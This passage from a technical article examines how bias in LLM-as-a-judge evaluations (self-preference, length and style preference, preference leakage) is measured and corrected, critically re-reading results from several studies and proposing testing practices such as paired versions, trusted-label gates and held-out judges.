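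Each model then compared its own answer with equally good answers by other models, in both orders, and counted as choosing itself only if it picked its own answer both times. For the baseline, the model compared equally good answers that were all by other models, and the researchers measured how often it picked the one they had designated as the target in both orders. The self-preference score is the difference between the two rates. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself at a rate of 0.741 and had a baseline of 0.434, so its score was +0.307. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured themselves, and nine significantly favoured others.

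The answers are only roughly equal. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, over twice the threshold. Human experts agreed with the labels of equal or unequal on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. If GPT-5 and Gemini both undervalue something that LongCat does well, a justified preference by LongCat for its own answers could be counted as bias.

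Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although they intend it to. By their definition, each answer in a third-party pair serves once as the target. If the judge picks X over Y in both orders, that counts as a success when X is the target and a failure when Y is. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences. The published pair counts suggest that they used a sample, but a random sample would give the same result on average.

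Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and also writes the longest answers. It would choose itself every time, against a baseline of 0.5, and so score +0.5 even if it had no preference for its own work. A tester can check for this by showing the same pairs to other judges. If they choose LongCat's answers about as often as LongCat does, the preference isn't specific to LongCat.

The score also depends heavily on consistency. Let *c* be the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, and *p* the share of those in which it picks itself. If *c* is the same for its own pairs and for third-party pairs, then

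score = *cp* − *c*/2 = *c*(*p* − ½).

An inconsistent judge will therefore look almost unbiased however strongly it favours itself in the verdicts that count.

| Judge | Chooses itself | Baseline | Score | Consistent pairs (*c*) | Picks itself when consistent (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 68% | 83% |
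| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% | 23% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.030 | 0.082 | −0.052 | 16% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 1% | 50% |

*The first three columns of figures are from Yang and colleagues. The last two are estimates from the formula above.*

LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2 pick their own answers about equally often when they choose consistently across both orders, and most of the gap between their scores comes from DeepSeek's lower consistency. Mistral-Nemo favors other models' answers slightly more than Claude does, but its score is less than a quarter as large. Llama-3.2-3B chose its own answer in both orders on only about seven of 1,004 pairs, so its score of nearly zero is very weak evidence about its preference.

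Yang and colleagues guard against this by also measuring discriminability, which is how often a judge picks the better answer in clear pairs, where the scores differ by at least 2.5 points. They treat judges below 80% as unqualified, which excludes Llama-3.2-3B, at 51%. Mistral-Nemo picked the better answer in 75% of the clear pairs but was consistent on only about 16% of the close ones.

### Judging one dimension at a time

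Yang and colleagues propose asking the judge to compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before making a final choice. The idea is that a judge drawn to its own style will find it harder to favour itself on five specific questions than on one general one. In four judges with high scores, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, to about +0.09.

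LongCat accounts for most of this average. The other three judges improved by only about 10% on average if the 31.5% is the fall in the average score, or about 19% if it is the average of the four falls. One of them, Gemma-3-12B, had a discriminability of 78%, below the researchers' threshold.

It's also doubtful that the judges considered each dimension separately. The paper describes a majority vote over the five choices, but the published prompt tells the judge to output only a single letter, so there are no separate votes to count. The experiment may only have tested a longer prompt that names five qualities and mentions reducing cognitive bias. Comparing it with a sham prompt of the same length would show whether the list of qualities matters.

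The fall in LongCat's score could also reflect lower consistency. By the formula above, the score would fall by 69.9% if LongCat went from picking its own answers in 85% of its consistent verdicts to picking them in about 61%. The score would fall just as far if the 85% stayed the same and consistency dropped from 87% to 26%. Only the first change would be a real improvement, since the second would just add noise. Reporting *c* and *p* before and after the mitigation would show which change happened.

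The paper states that discriminability remained comparable to the baseline, but its main text gives no figures.

The score's dependence on consistency also affects their results on reasoning. In their tests, ordinary step-by-step reasoning sometimes raised the self-preference score slightly. But if reasoning made the judges more consistent, their scores would rise even if they chose their own answers no more often among their consistent verdicts. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that reasoning increases self-preference.

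### Steering a judge away from itself

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference by steering a judge's internal activations. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models decided which summary was better, which sorted the verdicts into three groups:

- illegitimate self-preference, where Llama chose its own summary and the panel chose GPT-3.5's,
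- legitimate self-preference, where both chose Llama's,
- agreement, where both chose GPT-3.5's.

The researchers made one steering vector by taking the difference between Llama's average activations for biased and unbiased verdicts. They optimised a second vector directly to turn biased verdicts into unbiased ones. Either vector should push Llama away from its own summaries. A good correction would reverse every verdict in the illegitimate group and none in the other two.

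| Correction | Illegitimate self-preference reversed | Legitimate self-preference reversed | Agreement reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |

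*From Barzdukas and colleagues.*

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the illegitimate verdicts. But the averaged vector with authors hidden also reversed 87% of the legitimate ones, so after steering, Llama chose its own summary in only 13% of the cases where the panel thought it was better. It chose its own summary in 23% of the agreement cases, where the panel thought it was worse. This is severe over-correction, because the steered judge mostly rejects its own summaries whether or not they are good.

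If the three groups were the same size, the unsteered judge would agree with the panel 67% of the time. The averaged vector would lower this to 62%, and the optimised vector would leave it at 67%. Fine-tuning would raise it to 77%, even though it corrected only half of the illegitimate verdicts. However, fine-tuning used all the labelled examples, so its figures may come from cases the judge was trained on.

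The row for the prompt warning looks wrong. In that row, Llama reverses every legitimate verdict and no illegitimate one, which would require it to distinguish the two perfectly and then do the opposite of its instructions. The figures would make more sense if the last two columns of that row gave the share of verdicts preserved instead of reversed. The experiment is worth rerunning before using this row as a baseline.

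The three groups also leave out cases where Llama chose GPT-3.5's summary but the panel preferred Llama's. These cases are classed as unrecognised merit in the decomposition, and steering a judge away from its own answers could easily create more of them. A full test would include all four combinations of Llama's choice and the panel's preference.

There is also some doubt that the illegitimate verdicts were wrong. When the researchers checked the panel's decisions by hand, they agreed with 84.7% in the legitimate group and 90.5% in the agreement group, but only 43.8% in the illegitimate group. If they sided with Llama in the other 56.2%, most of its supposedly biased choices were right by their judgment, and reversing 97% of the verdicts in that group would have lowered the share of correct ones from about 56% to 44%.

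## Testing corrections that adjust the scores

Some mitigations leave the judge unchanged and subtract an estimated effect of length or style from its scores. The judge still prefers the same version of every counterfactual pair, so its signed bias score can't show whether the correction works. Testing such a correction requires checking whether the amount subtracted reflected bias or real quality.

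### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The benchmark's designers did not originally correct for length because people in their data, like the judge, preferred longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings by making them wordier.

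The standard correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's preferences:

probability of winning = logistic(*θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d*/*s*) + *ψγ*).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73%). *θ* is the model's strength relative to the baseline. *d* is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and +1, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. *γ* describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and *ψ* describes how much that difficulty affects the comparison with this model.

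The length-controlled win rate is the predicted probability with *d* set to zero, averaged over all the instructions. *γ* is estimated once from all the models together, and the other terms are then fitted to each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

The correction can be large enough to reverse the order of two models. It raised the win rate of a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, just below GPT-4's corrected rate.

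### What the validation showed

Dubois and colleagues checked the correction against the human votes in Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, so it could still be due to chance.

A high correlation with Arena also can't show that the length preference is gone, because Arena's voters tend to choose longer answers too. At most, it shows that the judge's preference no longer distorts the ranking much more than the voters' does. Rank correlation also depends only on the order of the models, so a correction that was somewhat too large would score just as well if it left that order unchanged.

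In the second check, which was closer to an experiment, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible and compared the resulting win rates.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
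| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

*Raw → corrected win rates in percent for five of the six models tested, from Dubois and colleagues.*

The relative spread across the three prompts reportedly fell from 25% to 10%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. Claude 2.1's range narrowed only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5's widened from 5.4 to 6.2, although its win rates also roughly doubled after the correction.

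It's hard to say what the corrected figures should be, because a concise answer may leave out something useful and so deserve a lower score. Some of Claude's remaining 12 points could be a fair penalty for missing content, and Mixtral's nearly identical scores could be over-correction if its detailed answers really were better. The study has no human ratings of the concise and detailed answers, which would settle this.

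### Arena's style control

Arena later applied a similar correction to its own human votes. Its rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, a regression that gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' strengths. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group then running Arena, added four style features to this regression: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements.

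Each feature enters the regression as a proportional difference, (A − B)/(A + B), which LMSYS then normalises. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. The regression has one set of style coefficients for all models, unlike the length-controlled win rate.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold type (0.019). When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so nearly three quarters of the apparent effect of lists came from their tendency to appear in longer answers. Similarly, some of the apparent effect of length could come from an unmeasured feature, such as thoroughness.

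| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

*Overall rank in Chatbot Arena in August 2024, from LMSYS. Models can share a rank.*

Style control clearly lowered the rankings of the two "mini" models and raised those of the Claude models. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts. Controlling for markdown moved Claude 3 Opus much further than controlling for length did, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals', and Opus probably used less markdown than most.

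LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. For example, an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and more often correct, and the regression would count some of the advantage of being correct as style. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to address this.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the regression to include the number of emojis and a five-level rating of emotional tone. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the ranking of search-assisted models went back to plain Bradley-Terry by default, because style affected votes differently there. This is a good reason not to use a style coefficient estimated on a different kind of task.

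In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena's regression now has a term for each of these preferences.

These two effects are easier to estimate than the effect of length. Arena picks the models at random, so the same model appears on both sides and follows both its own company's models and those of other companies. But random selection doesn't show whether the same-company advantage is unfair, because a model may be better at continuing a conversation that another model from its company started.

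### Why comparisons can't separate length from quality

An evaluator may want to correct the scores of individual answers instead of whole models. In this case, each answer has its own quality and one fixed length, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge's comparisons contain no information about how much of a score is bias.

They use the same kind of regression. If *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is its feature (say 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one) and *c* is the bias coefficient, the judge's log-odds of picking A over B are

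*θ*(A) − *θ*(B) + *c*(*x*(A) − *x*(B)),

plus a constant for any preference for the first position. Now add *δx* to the quality of every answer and subtract *δ* from the coefficient. The quality difference grows by *δ*(*x*(A) − *x*(B)) and the bias term shrinks by exactly the same amount, so every predicted verdict stays the same.

The comparisons reveal only each answer's apparent quality, *θ* + *cx*. Suppose A is elaborated and has an apparent quality of 3, while B is terse and has an apparent quality of 2.

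| Bias coefficient | Quality of A | Quality of B | Predicted rate of picking A | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 73% | A |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 73% | Neither |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 73% | B |

All three coefficients fit the verdicts equally well, but the first and last give opposite rankings. Asking the judge a thousand more times would only confirm the 73%. Adding more answers doesn't help either, because each one introduces another unknown, its own quality.

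Xu and colleagues confirmed this with four open judges and 48 pools of answers. They moved the coefficient up and down by as much as 1, refitted the qualities each time, and measured how much worse the fit became in nats. A difference of one nat means that one explanation makes the data about 2.7 times as probable as another. The fit changed by 0.0000 nats in every pool, even in those with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this result for any verdicts, including random ones, so the test checks the calculation but doesn't tell us anything new about judges. Xu and colleagues point out that statisticians have long known about this kind of problem.

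The effect of position escapes the problem, because each pair of answers can appear in both orders while their qualities stay the same.

### How corrections still produce a number

Software will return a bias coefficient anyway if the evaluator supplies a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. Xu and colleagues use a common prior that favours qualities close to the average and a coefficient close to zero. In the example, if we take the apparent qualities as known, their default settings give a coefficient of 0.83 and put A ahead by 0.17. A prior ten times as tight on the coefficient gives 0.33 and puts A ahead by 0.67, and the evaluator can't tell from the verdicts which result is right.

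This kind of prior treats any part of apparent quality that rises with length as bias, which is correct if length and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues designed their main experiment so that they were. Judges compared 30 short texts about the Moon. Each text combined six true or false statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half of the texts, chosen independently of quality, also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content.

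The next test used the judges' verdicts to pick out the five best texts. Correcting the scores raised the share of these texts found from 0.50 to 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.56 to 0.76 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the stronger judges found all five without a correction. The Bayesian model was no more accurate than simply regressing the scores on length and keeping the residuals, since both found an average share of 0.85 across the five most biased judges.

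The correction does harm when its assumption fails. In simulations, it helped steadily less as the correlation between length and quality rose, and it began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mostly on the size of the true bias and the number of answers. Correcting a simulated judge that had no bias lowered the share found from 0.86 to 0.79.

### Why length-controlled win rates are different

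The proof doesn't carry over directly to length-controlled win rates, because their quality term belongs to the model, not the individual answer. A model's answer may be longer than the baseline's on one prompt and shorter on another. If the model wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression can estimate *φ* from that variation. Changing *φ* would then change the predicted verdicts, and no single adjustment to *θ* could cancel the change on every prompt.

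This works only because the regression describes a model's quality on all 805 prompts with a strength term and a difficulty term. If every answer had its own quality parameter, we again could not use the comparisons to measure the effect of length. The method therefore relies instead on the assumption that answer length is unrelated to quality once we account for the model and the difficulty of the prompt.

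Suppose a judge has no length preference. On half the prompts, a model is good at the subject, writes much longer answers than the baseline and wins 70% of the time. On the other half, the answers are equally long and the model wins 50% of the time. Its true win rate is 60%. But the regression attributes the extra wins to length, because they occur only where the model's answers are longer, so it gives a length-controlled win rate of about 50%. The difficulty term would prevent this only if other models also did well on the same prompts.

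An evaluator can look for this problem by comparing the length coefficients of different models. A judge's preference for length shouldn't depend much on which model wrote the answer. If the coefficients still differ widely after being converted to a common scale, such as the effect of 100 extra words, length is probably a proxy for quality in some of them. The comparison should use similar prompts, since the judge's preference may differ by topic.

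Dubois and colleagues suggest that their correction could also help in reinforcement learning. That use is riskier because training needs a score for each answer, so errors that average out over 805 prompts could still reward the wrong answer on many of them.

### When a model's answers are always longer

The regression also needs data on answers about as long as the baseline's, a requirement statisticians call positivity. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes more than the baseline, its length-controlled win rate is extrapolated to shorter answers that the model never gave.

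The problem that Xu and colleagues describe comes back in extreme cases, such as when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's by two to four standard deviations. The tanh function turns these differences into values between 0.96 and 1.00, so the length term is almost the same on every prompt. The regression can then hardly distinguish the effect of length from the model's overall strength.

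Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty on *φ* to limit cheating through truncated answers. When the data can't separate the effect of length from the model's strength, this penalty shifts credit towards strength. A consistently wordy model would therefore keep some of the advantage that the correction is meant to remove.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected this had happened in one of their experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B in several ways and tested it on AlpacaEval and MixEval-Hard, which uses questions with known answers.

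| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | MixEval-Hard, June 2024 | MixEval-Hard, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's answers | +6.99 | +1,883 | +2.45 | +5.05 |
| Preferring GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of its own answers | +5.08 | +520 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Preferring whichever of its own answers a judge picked | +7.63 | +386 | +3.65 | +4.25 |

*Changes from the original model, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. The MixEval-Hard columns give the best result during training, in points.*

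The suspect result is in the first row, where the win rate rose by nearly seven points but the June score rose by only 2.45. The objection is sound in principle, but this example is weak evidence for it, because the third row has a similar mismatch with little extra length, and the first row looks much less odd on the August questions.

A tester can check for a lack of overlap by counting how often the model's answer is shorter than the baseline's, longer, or about the same length. The length-balanced win rate, another correction that Dubois and colleagues tried, makes a lack of overlap easier to notice. It averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter, so it becomes unstable when either group is small. It was otherwise less successful, with an Arena correlation of 0.95.

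If the answer lengths overlap too little, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the model for shorter or longer answers. This supplies the missing lengths, but the tester must still check whether the shorter answers lost useful content.

### Measuring the bias with two versions of the same content

For individual answers, Xu and colleagues solve the problem by having the judge compare a terse and an elaborated version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so quality cancels out of the formula, leaving only the bias coefficient and the position effect. The two versions are again a counterfactual pair, used here to set the size of a correction.

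Suppose the judge picks the elaborated version 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds of these rates are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the bias coefficient, and half their difference, 0.49, is the position effect.

Subtracting 0.90 from answer A's apparent quality of 3 leaves 2.10, so A is slightly better than answer B. But the ranking would reverse at a coefficient of 1, and with 100 pairs in each order the margin of error on the coefficient would be about ±0.3, so the evaluator should report A and B as too close to call. This tipping point is worth calculating for every close pair in a corrected ranking, because it shows which positions depend on the exact size of the correction.

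Xu and colleagues compared unpaired and paired designs on the same verdicts. Each version of a text had its own quality in the unpaired analysis, but both versions had the same quality in the paired analysis.

| Number of texts, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, separate qualities (nats) | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Evidence, shared quality (nats) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

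*How much the fit changes as the bias coefficient moves by up to 1 from its estimate, from Xu and colleagues.*

Even 10.8 nats is strong evidence, since the best coefficient then makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst one in the range. The prior on quality can still distort the estimate. With 40 texts, a weak prior moved the coefficient by 0.09 on average from the value that best fits the data, while a prior 25 times as strong moved it by 0.66. It is therefore better to use a weak prior on quality with this design, or none.

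The extra evidence comes entirely from the assumption that both versions are equally good, so these pairs need the same content checks as any other rewritten pairs. Otherwise the correction may penalise useful facts.

The coefficient also applies only to the kind of padding in the pairs used to estimate it. In every pair with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the version with authoritative-sounding elaboration, but it marked answers down for obvious filler. A correction estimated from the elaborated pairs would penalise filler a second time. Testers should estimate the coefficient on one set of pairs and check it on others, including pairs with a different kind of padding and pairs on different topics.

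### Where correcting for length helps and where it harms

Xu and colleagues also tried corrections on existing data sets, with very different results.

| Data | Standard | Measure | Before | After | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor | Human verdicts | Agreement | 0.58 | 0.86 | Fitted to the human verdicts |
| LLMBar, Manual | Human verdicts | Agreement | 0.63 | 0.80 | Fitted to the human verdicts |
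| LLMBar, Natural | Human verdicts | Agreement | 0.94 | 0.93 | Fitted to the human verdicts |
| SummEval | Human ratings | Share of best summaries found | 0.52 | 0.43 | Prior |
| Nectar | GPT-4's ranking | Share of two best answers found | 0.58 | 0.52 | Prior |

*From Xu and colleagues.*

Neighbor and Manual are parts of LLMBar in which the worse answer tends to look better. On Neighbor, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, but the longer answer was the better one only 13% of the time. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, so subtracting the effect of length also removed some information about real quality from the scores.

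The contrast is harder to interpret than it looks, because only the LLMBar correction used human verdicts. Xu and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the human verdict from the judge's preference and the differences in length and formatting, then tested it on held-out pairs. Human verdicts can show how far to discount length, which comparisons alone can't. On SummEval and Nectar, the correction relied only on the prior. A regression fitted to SummEval's human ratings might well have made no adjustment for length.

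The gain on Neighbor also needs a control. If the longer answer is right in only 13% of pairs, a rule that always picks the shorter one would be right in about 87%, provided few pairs are equally long. That is as good as the corrected judge's 0.86. If the researchers fitted the regression to each part of LLMBar separately, the regression could have reached this figure while giving the judge's scores almost no weight. Reporting the accuracy of length alone would show how much the judge contributes. The tester should also report accuracy on the pairs in which the longer answer is right, to check whether the corrected judge rejects longer answers regardless of quality.

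The SummEval result comes from only 20 articles, so the drop from 0.52 to 0.43 is uncertain. Nectar is weaker evidence of harm because its reference rankings come from GPT-4 and favor detailed answers. The correction may seem to remove quality there partly because it removes GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

### Switching the correction on only when labels support it

If the evaluator can't make paired versions, a few trusted labels can at least show whether a correction helps. Xu and colleagues propose a gate, in which the evaluator collects correct verdicts for a small number of pairs, from people or a stronger judge, and compares them with both the corrected and the uncorrected scores. The evaluator applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do.

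They tested the gate on pools where length was spurious and pools where it was a legitimate sign of quality, and drew 100 random sets of labels for each pool.

| Number of trusted labels | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction switched on, length spurious | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Correction switched on, length legitimate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of best answers found, length spurious | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

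*From Xu and colleagues. The 0% for five labels is rounded from two wrong decisions in 6,000.*

The gate almost never switched on a harmful correction. With ten or more labels, it switched on none in 60 pools, which puts the true rate for new pools below about 6%. But it often left a useful correction off. Where length was spurious, always correcting would have found 85% of the best answers, compared with about 61% for never correcting. Even with 40 labels, the gate achieved only about three fifths of that gain.

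The rule as stated doesn't quite fit these figures. With only five labels, the corrected and uncorrected scores should often agree with the labels equally well, and the rule would then switch the correction on. The very low error rate suggests the researchers used a stricter rule in practice. Anyone who copies the gate should decide in advance how to handle ties, and keeping the correction off is safer.

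At the prices Xu and colleagues paid in July 2026, 40 labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons for one pool. Reusing the decision on whether to apply the correction for 100 similar pools brings the added cost down to about 10% of the total. The decision carries over only if length relates to quality in the same way in every pool, so an evaluator who moves from chatbot answers to news summaries needs new labels. The labels also have to come from a source that doesn't share the bias. If the strong judge also favored long answers, a necessary correction would look harmful and the gate would keep it off.

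## Using held-out judges and trusted labels

Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a warning about length, tests each on 100 counterfactual pairs, and keeps the one with the lowest bias score. None of the warnings works, so the judge's true score is +0.20 with all of them. Chance typically moves each measured score by about 0.10 in either direction, so if the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 will be about +0.02 on average. The team would report that it had removed nine tenths of the bias, but the judge would score about +0.20 on new pairs with the same warning.

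Using more pairs would reduce this error, but it wouldn't help if the mitigation had fitted one rewriter's stock phrases or one judge's quirks.

### Dividing the material before tuning

The tester should therefore divide the questions, the models that write the answers, the judges and the trusted labels before tuning starts. A plan for a medium-sized test might look like this:

| | Development | Final test | Problem it exposes |
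|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 questions | 200 others, including a subject absent from development | A fit to particular questions or subjects |
| Answer-writing models | Six models | Three models from other families | A fit to the six models' style |
| Judges | The judge to be corrected | The same judge, plus two from other families | A correction that works on only one judge |
| Trusted labels | 100 labelled pairs | 300 labelled pairs | A fit to chance errors in the labels |

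*An invented plan.*

The corrected judge has to appear in both columns because it is the one being tested. Applying the same mitigation to the two new judges can show whether it works beyond the first one. Their verdicts can also serve as a second check on which answer is better, but only if they don't share the first judge's bias.

Introducing the new material in stages helps show where a mitigation fails. If the bias stays low on new questions but returns with new answer-writing models, the mitigation probably learned the old models' style. Once someone changes the mitigation in response to the final test results, the pairs used in that test become development data, and the next version needs new ones.

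### Choosing a standard

| Standard | Cost | Coverage | Its own biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable answers | Low once the questions exist | Mathematics, code and facts, but not the choice between two correct answers | Errors in the answer key, and no credit for clarity |
| Experts | High | Most questions in their field | Differences of school or taste, which a small group can't average out |
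| Crowd votes | Moderate | Everyday requests | A liking for long answers and lists, and missed factual errors |
| Other judges | Very low | Almost anything | Possibly the bias under test |

The right choice of trusted labels depends on the bias. Arena votes are a poor standard for testing a length correction on an accuracy benchmark, because the voters also tend to favour longer answers. A reasonable plan is to use verifiable answers for pairs where exactly one response is correct, and to have experts label pairs where both are correct. The labels used in the trusted-label gate for score corrections need to be chosen with the same care.

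### When a second judge is not independent

Judges from different companies can still share a bias, for example through their training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied one way this happens. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge these "students" against each other.

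The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with its win rate when the rival's teacher judges. If two students each win 62% of the time when their own teacher judges and 38% when the rival's does, the score is 24%.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
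| The writer was trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same series (GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

*Averages over two benchmarks for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, from Li and colleagues. The Gemini judges changed in the same way as the GPT judges.*

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo doesn't give an independent check. The older series scored only 2.8%, but older judges are also less able, and noisier verdicts would lower the score too.

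The score can't show which judge is biased. Without ties, the two students' win rates add up to 100%, so the score measures only how far the two judges disagree. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. If each judge had a fixed preference for its own student, Gemini's would be about 20 points and the other two would be close to zero. A second set of students, based on Qwen, gives nearly the same split. But GPT-4o and Llama may share a preference that Gemini lacks, and then their agreement would not be evidence that GPT-4o is fair. Human labels on the same response pairs would settle this, but the main experiment had none.

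The standard can also change how well a mitigation seems to work. When another model paraphrased the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how often the judge wrongly picked that model's answer, minus how often it wrongly picked the other one. Paraphrasing raised this difference from 17.8 to 18.7. A warning in the prompt left it at 18.3, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it slightly, to 15.6. Only calibration on a separate held-out set reduced it substantially, to 7.3. The two tests used different judges and answers, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a team that looked only at disagreement between judges would have been too confident in choosing paraphrasing.

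Leakage was smallest on mathematics and other questions with definite answers. Trusted labels are easiest to get for these questions, so a test that used only those labels would understate the bias.

Judges can also inherit bias from the verdicts they are trained on. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) trained Mistral-7B to judge by imitating the verdicts of either GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. It tested the resulting judges against human preferences and on pairs containing a deliberately bad answer from GPT-4 and a better one from another model.

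| Training data | Teacher | MT-Bench | Arena votes | Pairs with a bad GPT-4 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.695 | 0.565 | 0.269 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-4 | 0.700 | 0.583 | 0.182 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.538 | 0.314 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 0.734 | 0.585 | 0.253 |

*Accuracy, from Liu and colleagues.*

The judges taught by GPT-4 did better on both ordinary benchmarks but worse on the bad GPT-4 answers. A tester who picked an evaluator by its general agreement with people would have picked the one more likely to favour GPT-4. The trusted labels should therefore include pairs in which the suspect model's answer is worse.

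However, most of the failure in the last column has some other cause. Even the judges taught by GPT-3.5 were right only 27 to 31% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Answers designed to mislead would fool many judges regardless of which model taught them.

The bias seems to come partly from the teacher's written explanations as well as its verdicts. When Liu and colleagues trained only on examples where both teachers gave the same verdict, the gap between the judges shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0 on one training set but grew from 6.1 to 7.3 on the other, so filtering out disputed verdicts is not enough. Their remedy uses an "assistant" model to help filter the verdicts and rewrite the explanations. A tester who uses this remedy can't also use the assistant as a held-out judge, because it took part in the correction.

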